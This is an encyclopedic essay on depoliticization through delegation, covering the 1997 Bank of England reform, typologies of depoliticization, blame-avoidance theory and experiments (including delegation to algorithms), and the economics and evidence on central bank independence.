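# Depoliticization through delegation to technocratic and algorithmic bodies

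## What it means to take a decision out of politics

Depoliticization means moving a decision, or the visible responsibility for it, away from elected politicians and open political argument. Governments do it when they hand monetary policy to a central bank, the choice of medicines for a public health service to an expert panel, or the running of elections to a commission. Much of the academic work on the subject began with British economic policy in the 1990s, and the standard example is the transfer of interest-rate setting to the Bank of England in 1997.

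### The Bank of England in 1997

Until May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set the official interest rate after hearing advice from the Governor of the Bank of England at a monthly meeting. The Bank had little legal ground for resisting him. Parliament had nationalised it in 1946, and the Act of that year let the Treasury give it any directions that ministers thought necessary in the public interest, according to the Bank's account of its charter. Kenneth Clarke, Chancellor in the outgoing Conservative government, was proud of having used his own judgement. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he said on 20 May 1997 that "the Bank of England was wrong, I was right" in a disagreement two years earlier.

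His Labour successor, Gordon Brown, used the power once. On 6 May 1997, days after the election, he raised the rate from 6 to 6.25 per cent and announced that the Bank would take such decisions from then on. The Bank of England's *Monetary operations* (1997) records that a new Monetary Policy Committee made the next rise, to 6.5 per cent, on 6 June. Brown's plan gave the Committee nine members with one vote each: the Governor, two Deputy Governors, two senior Bank officials and four outside experts. A Treasury representative could attend and speak but had no vote. Until Parliament passed the necessary law in April 1998, the Committee set rates on the basis of Brown's *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997) and the Governor's consent.

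Ministers kept considerable power. In his *Statement by the Chancellor on the central economic objectives* (1997), Brown insisted that "the Government rather than the Bank of England must set the targets", and that June he set the inflation target at 2½ per cent (Hansard, 12 June 1997). The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. But the Treasury defines price stability, which it does at least once a year in a letter to the Governor (collected in HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*). Under the original design, the government also nominated seven of the nine Committee members, namely the Governor, the two Deputies and the four outsiders. It decides whether sterling floats or follows another currency, and in the same reform it took the management of government debt back from the Bank.

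The Treasury also has a reserve power to direct the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it (section 19, in *Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998). An order under this power lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No Chancellor has used the power, according to *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025), a history by two Bank lawyers.

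Ministers lost only the monthly decision on interest rates, but that was the one homeowners noticed. By 27 November 1997, Brown was already talking about it differently. Hansard records him telling MPs that "I increased interest rates" in May and that "the Committee" had since raised them by a further percentage point. When an MP asked what the rises had done to people's disposable income, Brown began his answer by pointing out that the Bank set the rates.

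### Definitions and typologies

In 2001 the political scientist Peter Burnham described depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". Wamsley's *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (2025) treats this as the field's founding definition. When a government delegates interest rates, for example, they remain a political matter, with winners and losers, but the government has stepped back from them. One attraction for politicians is that voters may then blame someone else for bad results. Burnham's *Depoliticisation* (2015) argues that governments may even gain control by stepping back. The political scientist Patrick Diamond describes something similar under New Labour, which passed operational work to arm's-length agencies while building up new policy and delivery units around the Prime Minister.

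Burnham's definition covers a lot of different manoeuvres. Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, tried to sort them, and their three tactics are still the usual starting point:

- Institutional depoliticization hands the decision to a body at arm's length from ministers. The Monetary Policy Committee is an example.
- Rule-based depoliticization leaves the decision with ministers but ties them to a published rule. New Labour's "golden rule", under which the government would borrow over the economic cycle only to invest, let a Chancellor refuse spending by pointing to the rule.
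- Preference-shaping depoliticization works through persuasion alone. Politicians tell the public that "there is no alternative", for instance because global markets would punish any other policy, and people stop demanding one.

Unlike the other tactics, persuasion transfers no power. A government can keep all its legal powers and still convince voters that it has no choice. Colin Hay's model gives more room to this possibility. He presented it in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) as part of his explanation of why citizens of rich democracies had become disenchanted with politics. *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, Leighton's review of the book, describes the model's four levels. The lowest is the realm of necessity, where no one can choose what happens. Above it, in ascending order, are the private sphere of individual and family choice, the public sphere of open debate outside government,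 and the governmental sphere, where the state decides. An issue becomes more political as it moves up these levels, as the smacking of children did when it turned from a family matter into a question for legislators.

Depoliticization is the same movement downwards. Central bank independence moves monetary policy one step down, from government to a quasi-independent body in the public sphere. Environmental damage moves further down when politicians treat it as a matter of consumer choice, and would reach the bottom if everyone came to see it as fate. Toplišek (2019), in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, objects that Hay's model describes this movement without explaining what starts it, because Hay places the causes in the perceptions of voters and politicians and leaves out the economic system that shaped them. This is a fair criticism of the model as a theory, but the model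 still works well enough for describing where an issue stands.

Matt Wood and Matthew Flinders built their own typology on Hay's, and Wood summarises it in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*. Governmental depoliticization is the familiar transfer of decisions from ministers to technocrats, whom governments choose for their expertise rather than their party. Societal depoliticization happens when the media, interest groups and politicians stop discussing an issue, so that it fades from public debate. Discursive depoliticization happens when people keep discussing an issue but as though only one outcome were possible. Wood's example is immigration. A country may argue about it constantly, but if the only policy under discussion is to limit it as far as possible, the issue is discursively depoliticized.

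Wood and Flinders meant this as a criticism. They argued that earlier scholars had looked almost entirely at ministers and had missed the journalists, campaigners and ordinary people who help decide whether an issue stays political. Burnham replied that the expansive uses of the word end in the "rather bland assertion that 'depoliticisation is everywhere'". Hay (2014), in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, also defended the earlier work, but for a different reason: it already contained the tools its critics wanted. The term's use has since broadened further. Buller, Dönmez and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Strategies of (De)Politicisation in Europe*, distinguish writers who treat depoliticization as a government strategy from those who treat it as the condition of a whole society where market ideas have pushed out serious disagreement.

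Burnham's argument is stronger when the aim is to measure effects. A transfer of power has a date and a legal text, so a researcher can compare trust or turnout before and after it, which is impossible with a condition that covers everything. Wamsley makes a similar criticism of Burnham, whose Marxist side treats depoliticization as something every capitalist state must do, which makes it hard to say what was special about 1997. But the governmental definition alone would miss a minister who keeps a power and denies having it, and that case matters a great deal for what voters think an election can change.

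### The chain of delegation

In a parliamentary democracy, power to decide passes down a chain:

voters → parliament → ministers → delegated body

At each step in the chain of delegation, a principal grants power to an agent who acts on its behalf. Voters elect members of parliament, a parliamentary majority keeps a government in office, and ministers or parliament give some decisions to a delegated body, meaning a public institution that is neither elected nor run day to day by elected politicians. Each agent is supposed to answer to its principal. In Britain, the Bank of England reports to a committee of the House of Commons, the Chancellor answers to Parliament for the inflation target, and MPs answer to voters at elections.

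An agent usually knows more than its principal and may want something different. Principals therefore choose agents carefully, write down the task, monitor the work and keep the power to impose a penalty. Brown's framework did this through appointments, the inflation target, published minutes and votes, and the reserve power. Central banks are unusual because the principal does not want full obedience. Brown gave the Committee its power so that it could set a rate he might dislike in the month before an election, because he thought suspicion of party motives was keeping Britain's long-term interest rates high.

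The extra link gives voters less direct control over interest rates. Someone angry about mortgage costs in early 1997 could vote against the party of the minister who set the rate. After the reform, the same person could vote against the party that set the target and picked most of the Committee, but could not vote out the Committee itself. How much control voters lose depends on how easily politicians can change the central bank's objectives. New Zealand's Labour government added employment to its central bank's objectives in 2019, and the next government removed it in 2023, so elections there could still change what the bank was required to do. The European Central Bank's objectives are set by a treaty between states, and no single national parliament can change them.

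### Efficacy and legitimacy

Political efficacy is the belief that one can understand and take part in politics (internal efficacy) and that the system responds when one does (external efficacy). A person can have one without the other. For example, an economics teacher may follow every meeting of the Monetary Policy Committee and still reasonably think that nothing she does will affect its vote. If delegation harms efficacy, it is more likely to harm external efficacy, though internal efficacy could also gradually weaken if only specialists seem able to discuss a policy area.

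Legitimacy here means people's acceptance of an authority, whether or not they like a particular decision. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, separated input legitimacy, which comes from people having had a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open procedure. Brown appealed to all three. An elected government would set the target, the Committee would publish its minutes and votes, and the economy would get low inflation and steadier growth. But because elected politicians no longer made the monthly decision, its legitimacy had to rest more on procedure and results, and an institution that relies on these is vulnerable when results are bad. Buller and colleagues describe critics who see the same shift across government, with politicians asking voters to judge "what works" and to care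 less about who decided.

### Three changes that go under one name

Much confusion comes from using "depoliticization" for three developments that need not occur together: politicians making fewer decisions, the public arguing less, and citizens participating less.

Politicians can give up a decision while people continue to argue about it. Wood's examples are fertility treatment and prostitution, which governments may handle at arm's length while the public debates them fiercely. Interest rates are another example, as the questions to Brown in November 1997 show. Argument can also fade while politicians keep all their powers. In 1962 the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand, whom Toplišek quotes, thought that Western politics was turning into "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". He was describing agreement between parties that had not lost any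 powers to agencies.

Delegating a decision does not necessarily reduce public participation. Citizens had no part in the monthly meeting between Chancellor and Governor, so the 1997 reform did not exclude them, and the Committee's published votes arguably gave them more information. Hay argues that people stop voting because they think politicians no longer decide anything important, and that politicians who give away responsibility are a main cause of public disaffection. But there are rival explanations, including weaker community ties and a lower voting age, so delegation cannot be inferred from falling turnout, or apathy from the creation of an agency.

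### When depoliticization is a good thing

Hardly anyone wants every decision to be political in the sense that the government of the day can control it. A minister who could decide criminal trials could use them against opponents. A ruling party that drew the constituency boundaries and counted the votes would be running an election in which it was also competing. Courts and electoral commissions take these decisions away from politicians, and most democrats think that elections are worth more as a result. Delegation in these cases protects voters' power to remove a government.

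Defenders of other delegated bodies often borrow this reasoning, which raises the question of how far it applies. Aytac's *Depoliticisation, Good and Bad* proposes that depoliticization is bad when it both arbitrarily treats as non-political something that closely resembles what we already call political and serves no greater social good that would justify it. Aytac's example of an arbitrary line is treating the workplace as non-political, since bosses hold authority over people much as governments do. Depoliticizing scientific evidence, by contrast, can be justified because party struggle over what the evidence shows can lead to disastrous policy.

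Electoral commissions pass this test easily. Interest rates are a harder case because they move money between savers and borrowers, much as taxes do. Clarke warned the Commons in 1997 that a cautious Bank would keep rates too high and that the unemployed would suffer for it. If the resemblance to taxation holds, the case for an independent central bank has to rest on its benefits, mainly lower inflation. Margaret Thatcher did not think those benefits were enough. Her Chancellors proposed an independent Bank more than once and could point to the record of other countries, but she refused because she would not transfer control from elected politicians to unelected technocrats. Salib and Ghazaleh add that politicians of the time may also have liked being able to use interest rates before an election.

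## Why politicians delegate, and whether it shields them from blame

Gordon Brown's reform gave him a way to deflect complaints about interest rates, but this does not prove that he delegated for that reason or that voters blamed him less. A government may delegate to bring down long-term rates and gain a defence against complaints only as a by-product. Voters may also blame a Chancellor whoever sets the rates.

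### What each motive predicts

Scholars usually explain delegation by one of four motives. Politicians who want to escape blame are unlikely to say so, but the motives lead to different predictions about what politicians delegate and when.

| Motive | Decisions a politician should give away | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Complex ones, where experience improves judgement | At any time, whatever the polls show |
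| Credible promises | Ones where breaking a promise later would be tempting | When investors or other governments doubt the government's word |
| Protection from successors | Ones that political rivals would reverse | Before an election the government expects to lose |
| Escaping blame | Risky or unpopular ones | When visible losses are likely |

The expertise motive has a long history. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that people take better care of an office they expect to keep, and *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power* (Eggertsson and Le Borgne, 2005) turned his argument into a formal model. An official with a long contract has good reason to learn a difficult job, because what they learn will also improve later decisions. Job security also makes it easier to take unpopular decisions. Suppose the public wants a rate cut, but the person in charge has better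 evidence that rates should rise. A politician who defies the public and turns out to be wrong looks incompetent and loses the next election, while one who wrongly follows the public has made the same mistake as everyone else, so it is safer to ignore the better evidence. An official whom voters cannot remove does not face this pressure, although an incompetent one may then stay for years.

In this model, voters benefit whenever politicians choose to delegate, but politicians who enjoy the power of office keep some tasks that experts would do better.

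Credibility matters when a politician gains from making a promise and would later gain from breaking it. The standard example is a promise of low inflation, which is easier to believe if someone else sets interest rates. But Alesina and Tabellini (2005) point out in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* that promises about taxes and spending are probably even more tempting to break, and governments keep their budgets under political control. Credibility may explain why it is useful to delegate interest rates, but it does not explain why politicians don't delegate taxes and spending too.

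A government that wants to keep a policy out of its successors' hands should delegate when it expects to lose power. Brown does not fit this pattern, since he gave up control of interest rates days after a landslide.

*Opportunistic, not Optimal Delegation* (Baerg, Gray and Willisch 2020) adds fear of rivals to the usual list of motives. Central bank governors can become political rivals. Viktor Yushchenko ran Ukraine's central bank before he became president, and Josef Tošovský left the Czech central bank to become prime minister in 1998 and later returned. The paper's data cover 163 governors in 29 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2012, and 40 per cent of them had political experience before they took the job. A leader who appoints such a person does not want to give a future opponent an independent power base, so leaders offer more independence to technocrats. They have less reason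 to deter future rivals, however, when the next election is close.

The data fit this account fairly well. Central banks under politically experienced governors had less independence in setting policy, and the gap narrowed as the appointing politician's electoral margin shrank. If leaders had wanted expertise, or to constrain their successors, governors with doctorates in economics should have gained independence as elections tightened, and they did not. The pattern depends somewhat on how political competition is measured. When it was measured by protests instead of vote margins, the pattern was weak for policy independence and stronger for legal limits on lending to the government. The study also measures only formal independence. Still, it is good evidence that politicians' own careers affect how much power they give away, though it does not show that they do so to avoid blame.

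### The scapegoat in theory

The idea that politicians delegate to avoid blame comes mainly from the political scientist Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), he argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, which he called negativity bias. A pensioner who loses ten pounds a week is more likely to remember it at the next election than a taxpayer who gains ten pounds. Weaver concluded that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit.

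Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorted strategies for avoiding blame into three kinds. Presentational strategies are excuses and spin. Agency strategies, which include delegation, arrange who will be formally responsible. Policy strategies involve choosing procedures that leave little for anyone to be blamed for, such as a fixed formula that an official merely applies. An automated system could serve as an agency or a policy strategy, since it can look like a separate decision-maker or like a rule.

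Alesina and Tabellini worked out what a politician who cares only about re-election and an easy life would delegate. In their model, the result *y* of a task depends on the policymaker's ability θ and effort *a*. For some tasks it also depends on luck, ε, which averages zero:

safe task: *y* = θ + *a*

risky task: *y* = θ + *a* + ε

Nobody knows a policymaker's ability in advance, including the policymaker. Voters see only the result, but they can predict effort. They can therefore work out ability exactly unless the task is risky, in which case they cannot tell ability from luck.

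Now suppose that voters are risk-averse, so that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. Their satisfaction is then a concave function *u* of the result. At the election they choose between the incumbent and an unknown challenger with ability θ′. If the incumbent has kept the safe task and delegated the risky one, the chance of re-election is

Pr[*u*(θ + *a*) ≥ E *u*(θ′ + *a*)] > ½

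The left side of the inequality in brackets is what voters will get from an incumbent they know, and the right side is the average of what they might get from an unknown challenger. Because voters dislike gambles, they will re-elect even an incumbent who is slightly below average. An incumbent who had kept the risky task would lose part of this advantage, because voters would be gambling on both candidates. Politicians therefore have a reason to delegate risky tasks. However, voters can accurately judge how well a politician does a safe task, so the politician has to work harder at it.

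Politicians can, however, be expected to keep control of taxes and spending, whether or not that is best for society, because redistribution helps them win votes. An incumbent who needs two of three votes can give two voters half the available money each and the third nothing. If voters expect only an equal third from the challenger, the incumbent can perform rather badly and still win. Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, ask which tasks bureaucrats ought to have and also conclude that politicians should keep redistribution.

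This model matches what governments do better than the other accounts. Brown kept control of taxes but delegated decisions on interest rates, which can easily go wrong and whose effects economists dispute. But the model depends on voters holding politicians responsible only for the tasks they have kept. If voters still blame the minister for a risky task after it is delegated, the minister gains nothing by delegating it. Experiments can test whether voters do this.

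### Blame in experiments

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published the best-known laboratory test in 2012. It adapts the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others have to accept the division. Their version has four players: A, B and two receivers.

1. A faces a choice between two divisions of 20 points. The fair one gives everyone 5. The unfair one gives A and B 9 each and leaves the receivers with 1 each.
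2. A either chooses a division or hands the choice to B, who then has to make it.
3. The receivers learn who chose and what they chose.
4. A receiver can pay to take points away from A, B or both.

Receivers punished mainly A when A chose the unfair division, but mainly B if A delegated the choice and B chose the same division. They did this even though A had made B's choice possible and earned just as much from it. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, because they delegated more often when receivers could punish.

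In the original experiment, B, the delegate, could choose the fair division. Other economists then removed that option, and the person who delegated still received less punishment. This result is harder to defend than the original one, because someone who passes a decision to a delegate with no options has in effect made it.

Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, doubted that such games measured blame, because players may take points from someone without thinking that an unequal division is wrong. Hill gave participants short stories about the US Congress and administrative agencies and asked how blameworthy each was. In one version, Congress delegated to an agency that was powerless to change the outcome. Participants still blamed Congress significantly less than when it brought about the same outcome directly. Well-informed, rational voters would blame Congress according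 to how much control it had, so they should have rated it the same in both versions.

Oliver James and colleagues (2016) asked roughly 1,000 people in England how much they blamed local politicians for poor street maintenance. Some read that politicians managed the service, others that a unit inside local government or a private firm under contract did, and the rest read nothing about who managed it. People who read that politicians were in charge blamed them more than people who read nothing about who was. Compared with those who read that politicians were in charge, people who read about the government unit blamed politicians less, but people who read about the private firm did not. Perhaps people hold politicians responsible for choosing the firm.

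*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in the two East Asian societies, as the researchers had expected on cultural grounds. The larger study makes it more likely that contracts shield politicians too, but because the two studies disagree, it isn't safe to assume that all forms of delegation have the same effect.

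All these studies are limited because participants learn who made the decision from a neutral sentence on a screen, whereas voters learn it from politicians, journalists and campaigners who have reasons to tell them different things.

### Blame shifted and blame made unclear

Outside the laboratory, delegation might protect a government in two ways. In blame shifting, people criticise a policy as much as before but blame the body now responsible for it. In blame obfuscation, fewer people blame anyone, because the policy is now carried out where domestic critics do not watch closely. Delegating to an independent body should work well for shifting blame, since the government can plausibly deny controlling it. Delegating to a private company or foreign government should work better for keeping a policy out of view.

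Newspaper coverage of two European crises fits this distinction. Researchers collected 424 statements from *The Guardian* and from two quality newspapers each in Germany, France and Austria. Each statement assigned responsibility to EU governments or to the bodies acting for them. The researchers compared the year after one act of delegation with the year after another.

In the euro crisis, EU governments first ran bailouts through funds they controlled. From July 2012 the rescue depended more on the European Central Bank, whose president, Mario Draghi, had promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The newspapers studied carried 112 statements of blame in the year after May 2010 and 89 in the year after July 2012, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share aimed at governments fell from 62 to 34 per cent, while the central bank's share rose from 8 to 43 per cent. Germany's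 finance minister criticised the bank, and so did a politician from a rival party who could have attacked the minister instead.

In border control, by contrast, EU governments drew less blame when they delegated to a foreign force. They had relied on Frontex, the EU's own border agency, to patrol the Mediterranean, but in 2017 they turned increasingly to the Libyan coast guard, which they supplied with money, equipment and training. Statements of blame fell from 164 in the year studied for Frontex to 59 in the year studied for the Libyan coast guard. Governments' share of the blame was similar, at 38 and 31 per cent, but the number of statements against them fell from 63 to 18. Newspapers still reported the suffering of migrants at sea, but more often as something happening in Libya. Governments had no need to blame the coast guard and mostly kept quiet about it.

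The obvious weakness in these comparisons is that both crises had eased by the later year, and people assign less blame when there is less to be angry about. The researchers reply that easing pressure should have affected both cases in the same way, whereas blame fell sharply only for border control. That is reasonable, but it holds only if the pressure eased by roughly similar amounts in both cases. The shift in targets during the euro crisis is more convincing, because a calmer crisis would not by itself move blame from governments to the central bank.

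### One experiment, two conclusions

Newspapers report whom public figures blame, but voters may assign blame differently. In the summer of 2024, a team led by Tal Sadeh ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,724 residents of Germany chose between pairs of imaginary parties. The team randomly varied nine features of each party and its situation, including whether the party was in government, whether taxpayers had just paid for a bank rescue, and how far the EU rather than the German authority supervised banks. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes support.

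The team reported the results in two drafts with conflicting conclusions. In January, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* that delegation on average gave governments no protection. In April, they concluded in *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations* (2025) that it did. In the April analysis, a governing party lost 18.3 percentage points of support after a taxpayer-funded rescue when only the German authority supervised banks. Any EU role in supervision reduced the loss by 11.4 points, to 6.9.

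In the January draft, the team counted supervision as EU supervision only when the EU did most or all of it, while in the April draft they counted any EU role. When they used a stricter definition in the April analysis, the protective effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that respondents cared only whether the EU was involved, not how much. If so, the effect would be expected to shrink somewhat under a stricter definition, because the comparison group would include governments that share supervision with the EU and already benefit from the protection.

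A more serious problem is that the April result depends on forcing respondents to choose between parties. Respondents could first choose neither party, and the January conclusion rests on those answers. In them, a bank rescue hurt all parties, in government or not, and EU supervision did not significantly protect governing parties. Real voters can stay at home, so this version is arguably closer to an election. The drafts also give opposite results for left-wing governments, which EU supervision protected most in the April analysis and harmed in the January one. Sadeh and colleagues chose Germany as a hard test because Germans are relatively pro-European and their national bank regulator is already independent of ministers. Even so, an effect that depends on how the answers are coded is weak evidence that delegation protects a government.

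### Do machines absorb blame?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that delegating to a machine can deflect blame from the person who chose to use it, even though nobody can punish the machine.

Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles. Participants then decided whether another person's pay would depend on the participant's own performance or on a delegate's. The delegate was another person in the session for some participants and an algorithm for others. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the session did, and they showed participants its record. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay as a reward or punishment.

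In this experiment, when the delegate did well, it made no difference to how decision-makers were judged whether the delegate was a person or a machine. When the delegate did badly, they were blamed significantly less if it was a machine. The algorithm was no less reliable than the people, so a difference in skill cannot explain this. People may feel that a delegator has less control over a machine's failure. However, participants did not anticipate this advantage and were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. Politicians may learn of it faster because they have advisers and experience of scandals.

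Other research is less consistent. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less outrage than the same discrimination by a person, and other researchers report that people who supervise an AI system receive less blame than people who work without one. But when Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp had players share a decision with a computer, the players felt about as responsible and guilty as those who shared it with a person. Madeleine Elish warns of the opposite effect, in which the human operator of an automated system becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a failure they could barely control.

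These findings may be compatible, because they concern people in different positions. Feier and colleagues studied someone who chose to hand over a task, while Elish is concerned with someone left nominally in charge of a machine. In government, the first could be a minister who introduces a system to assess benefit claims, and the second a caseworker who approves its output. If both effects hold there, the system would shield the minister from blame and expose the caseworker to it. But the minister may be less protected than Feier and colleagues' study suggests, because it used a puzzle worth only a few euros. Claimants who have wrongly lost their income have a much stronger reason to find out who introduced the system.

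### Where blame returns to the politician

Some attempts to shift blame fail even where they seem likely to work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble on strict conditions, has a reputation as an ideal scapegoat. In *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026) report a survey experiment run in June 2023 in Pakistan, where they expected scapegoating to work. They tested two strategies, one in which the government openly blamed the IMF for unpopular economic policies and one in which it kept quiet and let others blame the IMF. Neither shifted responsibility to the IMF. Heads of government in major borrower countries may already suspect this, since they defend the IMF in public more often than they blame it.

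Blame also depends on what went wrong. *No Place to Hide* (Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, 2024) examined public blame for two failures of EU foreign policy and two of EU environmental policy. When the EU failed to act, or member states failed to comply with its decisions, critics could see which governments were responsible and blamed them. The EU became the main target only when it performed badly and responsibility was unclear. Delegation therefore does little to shield a government that visibly blocked a decision or broke a rule, even if a joint body was formally in charge.

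Delegated bodies can also defend themselves. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl argue in *No Defenseless Scapegoats! Blame Avoidance Strategies of International Organizations* that international bodies sometimes ignore blame from their member states, but at other times obscure their own responsibility or attack the governments that accused them. Central banks and regulators likewise have press offices and reputations to protect. Software has neither, which should make it easier to blame. But when the British prime minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the 2020 exam grades, his critics could point out that a public regulator had designed it on a minister's instructions.

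## Independent central banks and public trust

Economists usually defend central bank independence as a way to make promises believable. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that even a well-meaning government will drift away from its best long-run policy if it can change course at any time, and in 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the idea into a model of inflation. The model gives governments a good reason to let someone else set interest rates, but it does not show whether citizens will trust the people who set them.

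### The inflation-bias argument

Inflation can raise employment for a while if it comes as a surprise. Suppose workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year expecting prices to rise by 2 per cent, but prices rise by 5 per cent instead. Firms earn more for what they sell but pay the same wages, so they hire more people. If everyone had expected 5 per cent, wages would have gone up to match and firms would have had no reason to hire more people.

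A government that wants high employment will find such surprises tempting. Call inflation π, the inflation that the public expects πᵉ, and the weight that the government puts on extra output λ. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster the higher inflation goes. The second is the benefit of a surprise. By the time the government acts, the public has already formed its expectations, so the government can only choose π. Each small increase in inflation adds harm in proportion to π and benefit in proportion to λ, and the government keeps going until the two are equal:

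d*L*/dπ = π − λ = 0, so π = λ

But people can work this out too, so they expect inflation of λ. Because inflation does not surprise them, output does not rise, and the only effect is the harm from inflation, ½λ².

With λ = 4, the government's loss in each case is:

| | Inflation turns out to be 0 | Inflation turns out to be 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public expects 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Public expects 4 | 16 | 8 |

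Everyone would be better off if the public expected zero inflation and got it than if it expected 4 per cent and got that. But if the public expected zero, the government would do better still by inflating, so the public has no reason to expect zero. Once people expect 4 per cent, delivering zero would cause a recession, at a loss of 16, so the government delivers 4 per cent and bears a loss of 8, even though nobody has made a mistake. Economists call the unwanted extra inflation the inflation bias. The wider problem, in which a plan stops being attractive once other people have relied on it, is called time inconsistency.

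Suppose the government gives the decision to a central banker who cares less about output and has λ = 1. Inflation will be 1 per cent, as the public expects. The government's loss, measured with its own λ of 4, is ½ × 1² − 4(1 − 1) = 0.5. The government has cut its loss from 8 to 0.5 without giving up any output by appointing someone who does not share its priorities.

By this reasoning, the best banker would care about nothing except inflation. Kenneth Rogoff explained in 1985 why that goes too far. Some shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, push up inflation and unemployment together, and a central bank has to decide how much of each to accept. The simple loss above cannot capture this, because it values a point of output equally in a boom and in a slump. The standard version, which Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, take as their starting point,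 treats large swings in unemployment as worse than small ones. With slightly different symbols, it is

*L* = ½(*u* + *k*)² + ½θπ²

Here *u* is unemployment measured from its normal rate, *k* is how far below normal policymakers would like it to be, and θ is how much the banker dislikes inflation. Average inflation is then *k*/θ. If an unforeseen shock would raise unemployment by *s*, the banker lets it rise by *s* × θ/(1 + θ) and accepts *s*/(1 + θ) of extra inflation.

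With *k* = 4 and a shock of 2 points, a banker with θ = 1 produces average inflation of 4 per cent and lets the shock add one point each to unemployment and inflation. A stricter banker with θ = 4 lowers average inflation to 1 per cent, but lets unemployment rise by 1.6 points to hold the extra inflation from the shock to 0.4. Rogoff concluded that a government should choose a banker stricter than society, though not infinitely strict.

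The argument also assumes that the government will not interfere with the central banker. If ministers could easily overrule or replace an unhelpful governor, the public would foresee this and expect 4 per cent inflation again. A law granting independence is therefore useful only to the extent that it changes what politicians can do.

### What independence has delivered

Governments have largely followed the economists' advice. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) tracks the legal position of central banks in 155 countries over a century and finds a continuing rise in independence among rich and poor countries alike. The Bank of England gained its new powers in 1997, near the peak of this wave of reforms and a year before the ECB was created. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) reports from Romelli's data that 35 reforms after 2016 increased independence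 and only 7 reduced it. It also cites Ana Carolina Garriga, who is less optimistic about the trend and finds numerous reductions over the past two decades.

Inflation fell over much of the same period, and central bankers saw a connection. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) conclude in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, another version of their survey, that most recent studies of changes in the law find lower inflation where central banks are more independent.

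It is harder to show that independence caused the fall in inflation. Countries with large financial sectors, which tend to dislike inflation, were among the first to reform and might have kept prices under control without it. Other countries reformed after a bout of high inflation, which would probably have eased somewhat anyway. From the 1990s, globalisation also held prices down almost everywhere. In the lecture *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, Isabel Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board and a firm defender of independence, concedes that central banks in those years were "largely pushing on an open door".

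In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, published by the ECB, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque tried to isolate the effect of central bank laws using data from 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. They scored each country's law from 0 to 1 on 42 criteria, including rules about the governor and lending to the government. Their main outcome was excess money growth, which is growth in the money supply minus growth in real output. When this stays high for years, prices usually rise. They also measured credibility by how far inflation strayed from the bank's announced target.

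To separate cause from coincidence, they used reforms in neighbouring countries, since a government that reforms because its neighbours have done so is less likely to be reacting to its own inflation. By this method, a rise of one percentage point in the index reduced excess money growth by 21 per cent after ten years and improved credibility by almost 15 per cent. One reform can move the index by far more than a point, so the sizes of these effects are hard to take literally, though their direction is more believable. But neighbours also share trade, economic fashions and downturns, any of which could slow money growth without a central bank law.

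The effects differed greatly between countries. Jung and colleagues found effects in democracies but no significant effect in autocracies, where a ruler can more easily ignore the law. The effects were larger where public debt exceeded 90 per cent of national income, which makes sense because a heavily indebted government has the most to gain from printing money. They were weak or absent in countries with an inflation target, partly because most of these countries already had very independent central banks.

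The inflation of 2021–23 tested independent central banks more severely than the preceding decades had. Schnabel thinks they passed. They raised rates although this threatened growth and made government debt more expensive, and in many countries people continued to expect low inflation in the long run. In the 1970s, by contrast, an oil shock had led to a wage-price spiral that only a deep recession could stop. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because supply problems helped cause the recent inflation and their easing helped end it. Central banks had also forecast far too little inflation, and some had to abandon guidance they had given the public about interest rates.

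### Independence in law and in practice

An index of laws cannot capture informal political pressure, such as a telephone call from a finance minister. Carola Binder collected reports of political pressure on 118 central banks in the 2010s and found that about one in ten faced it in an average year, including banks with strong legal protection. Politicians nearly always wanted looser policy. Eijffinger and de Haan find that politicians who are not populists also apply pressure, and that it often changes what the bank does.

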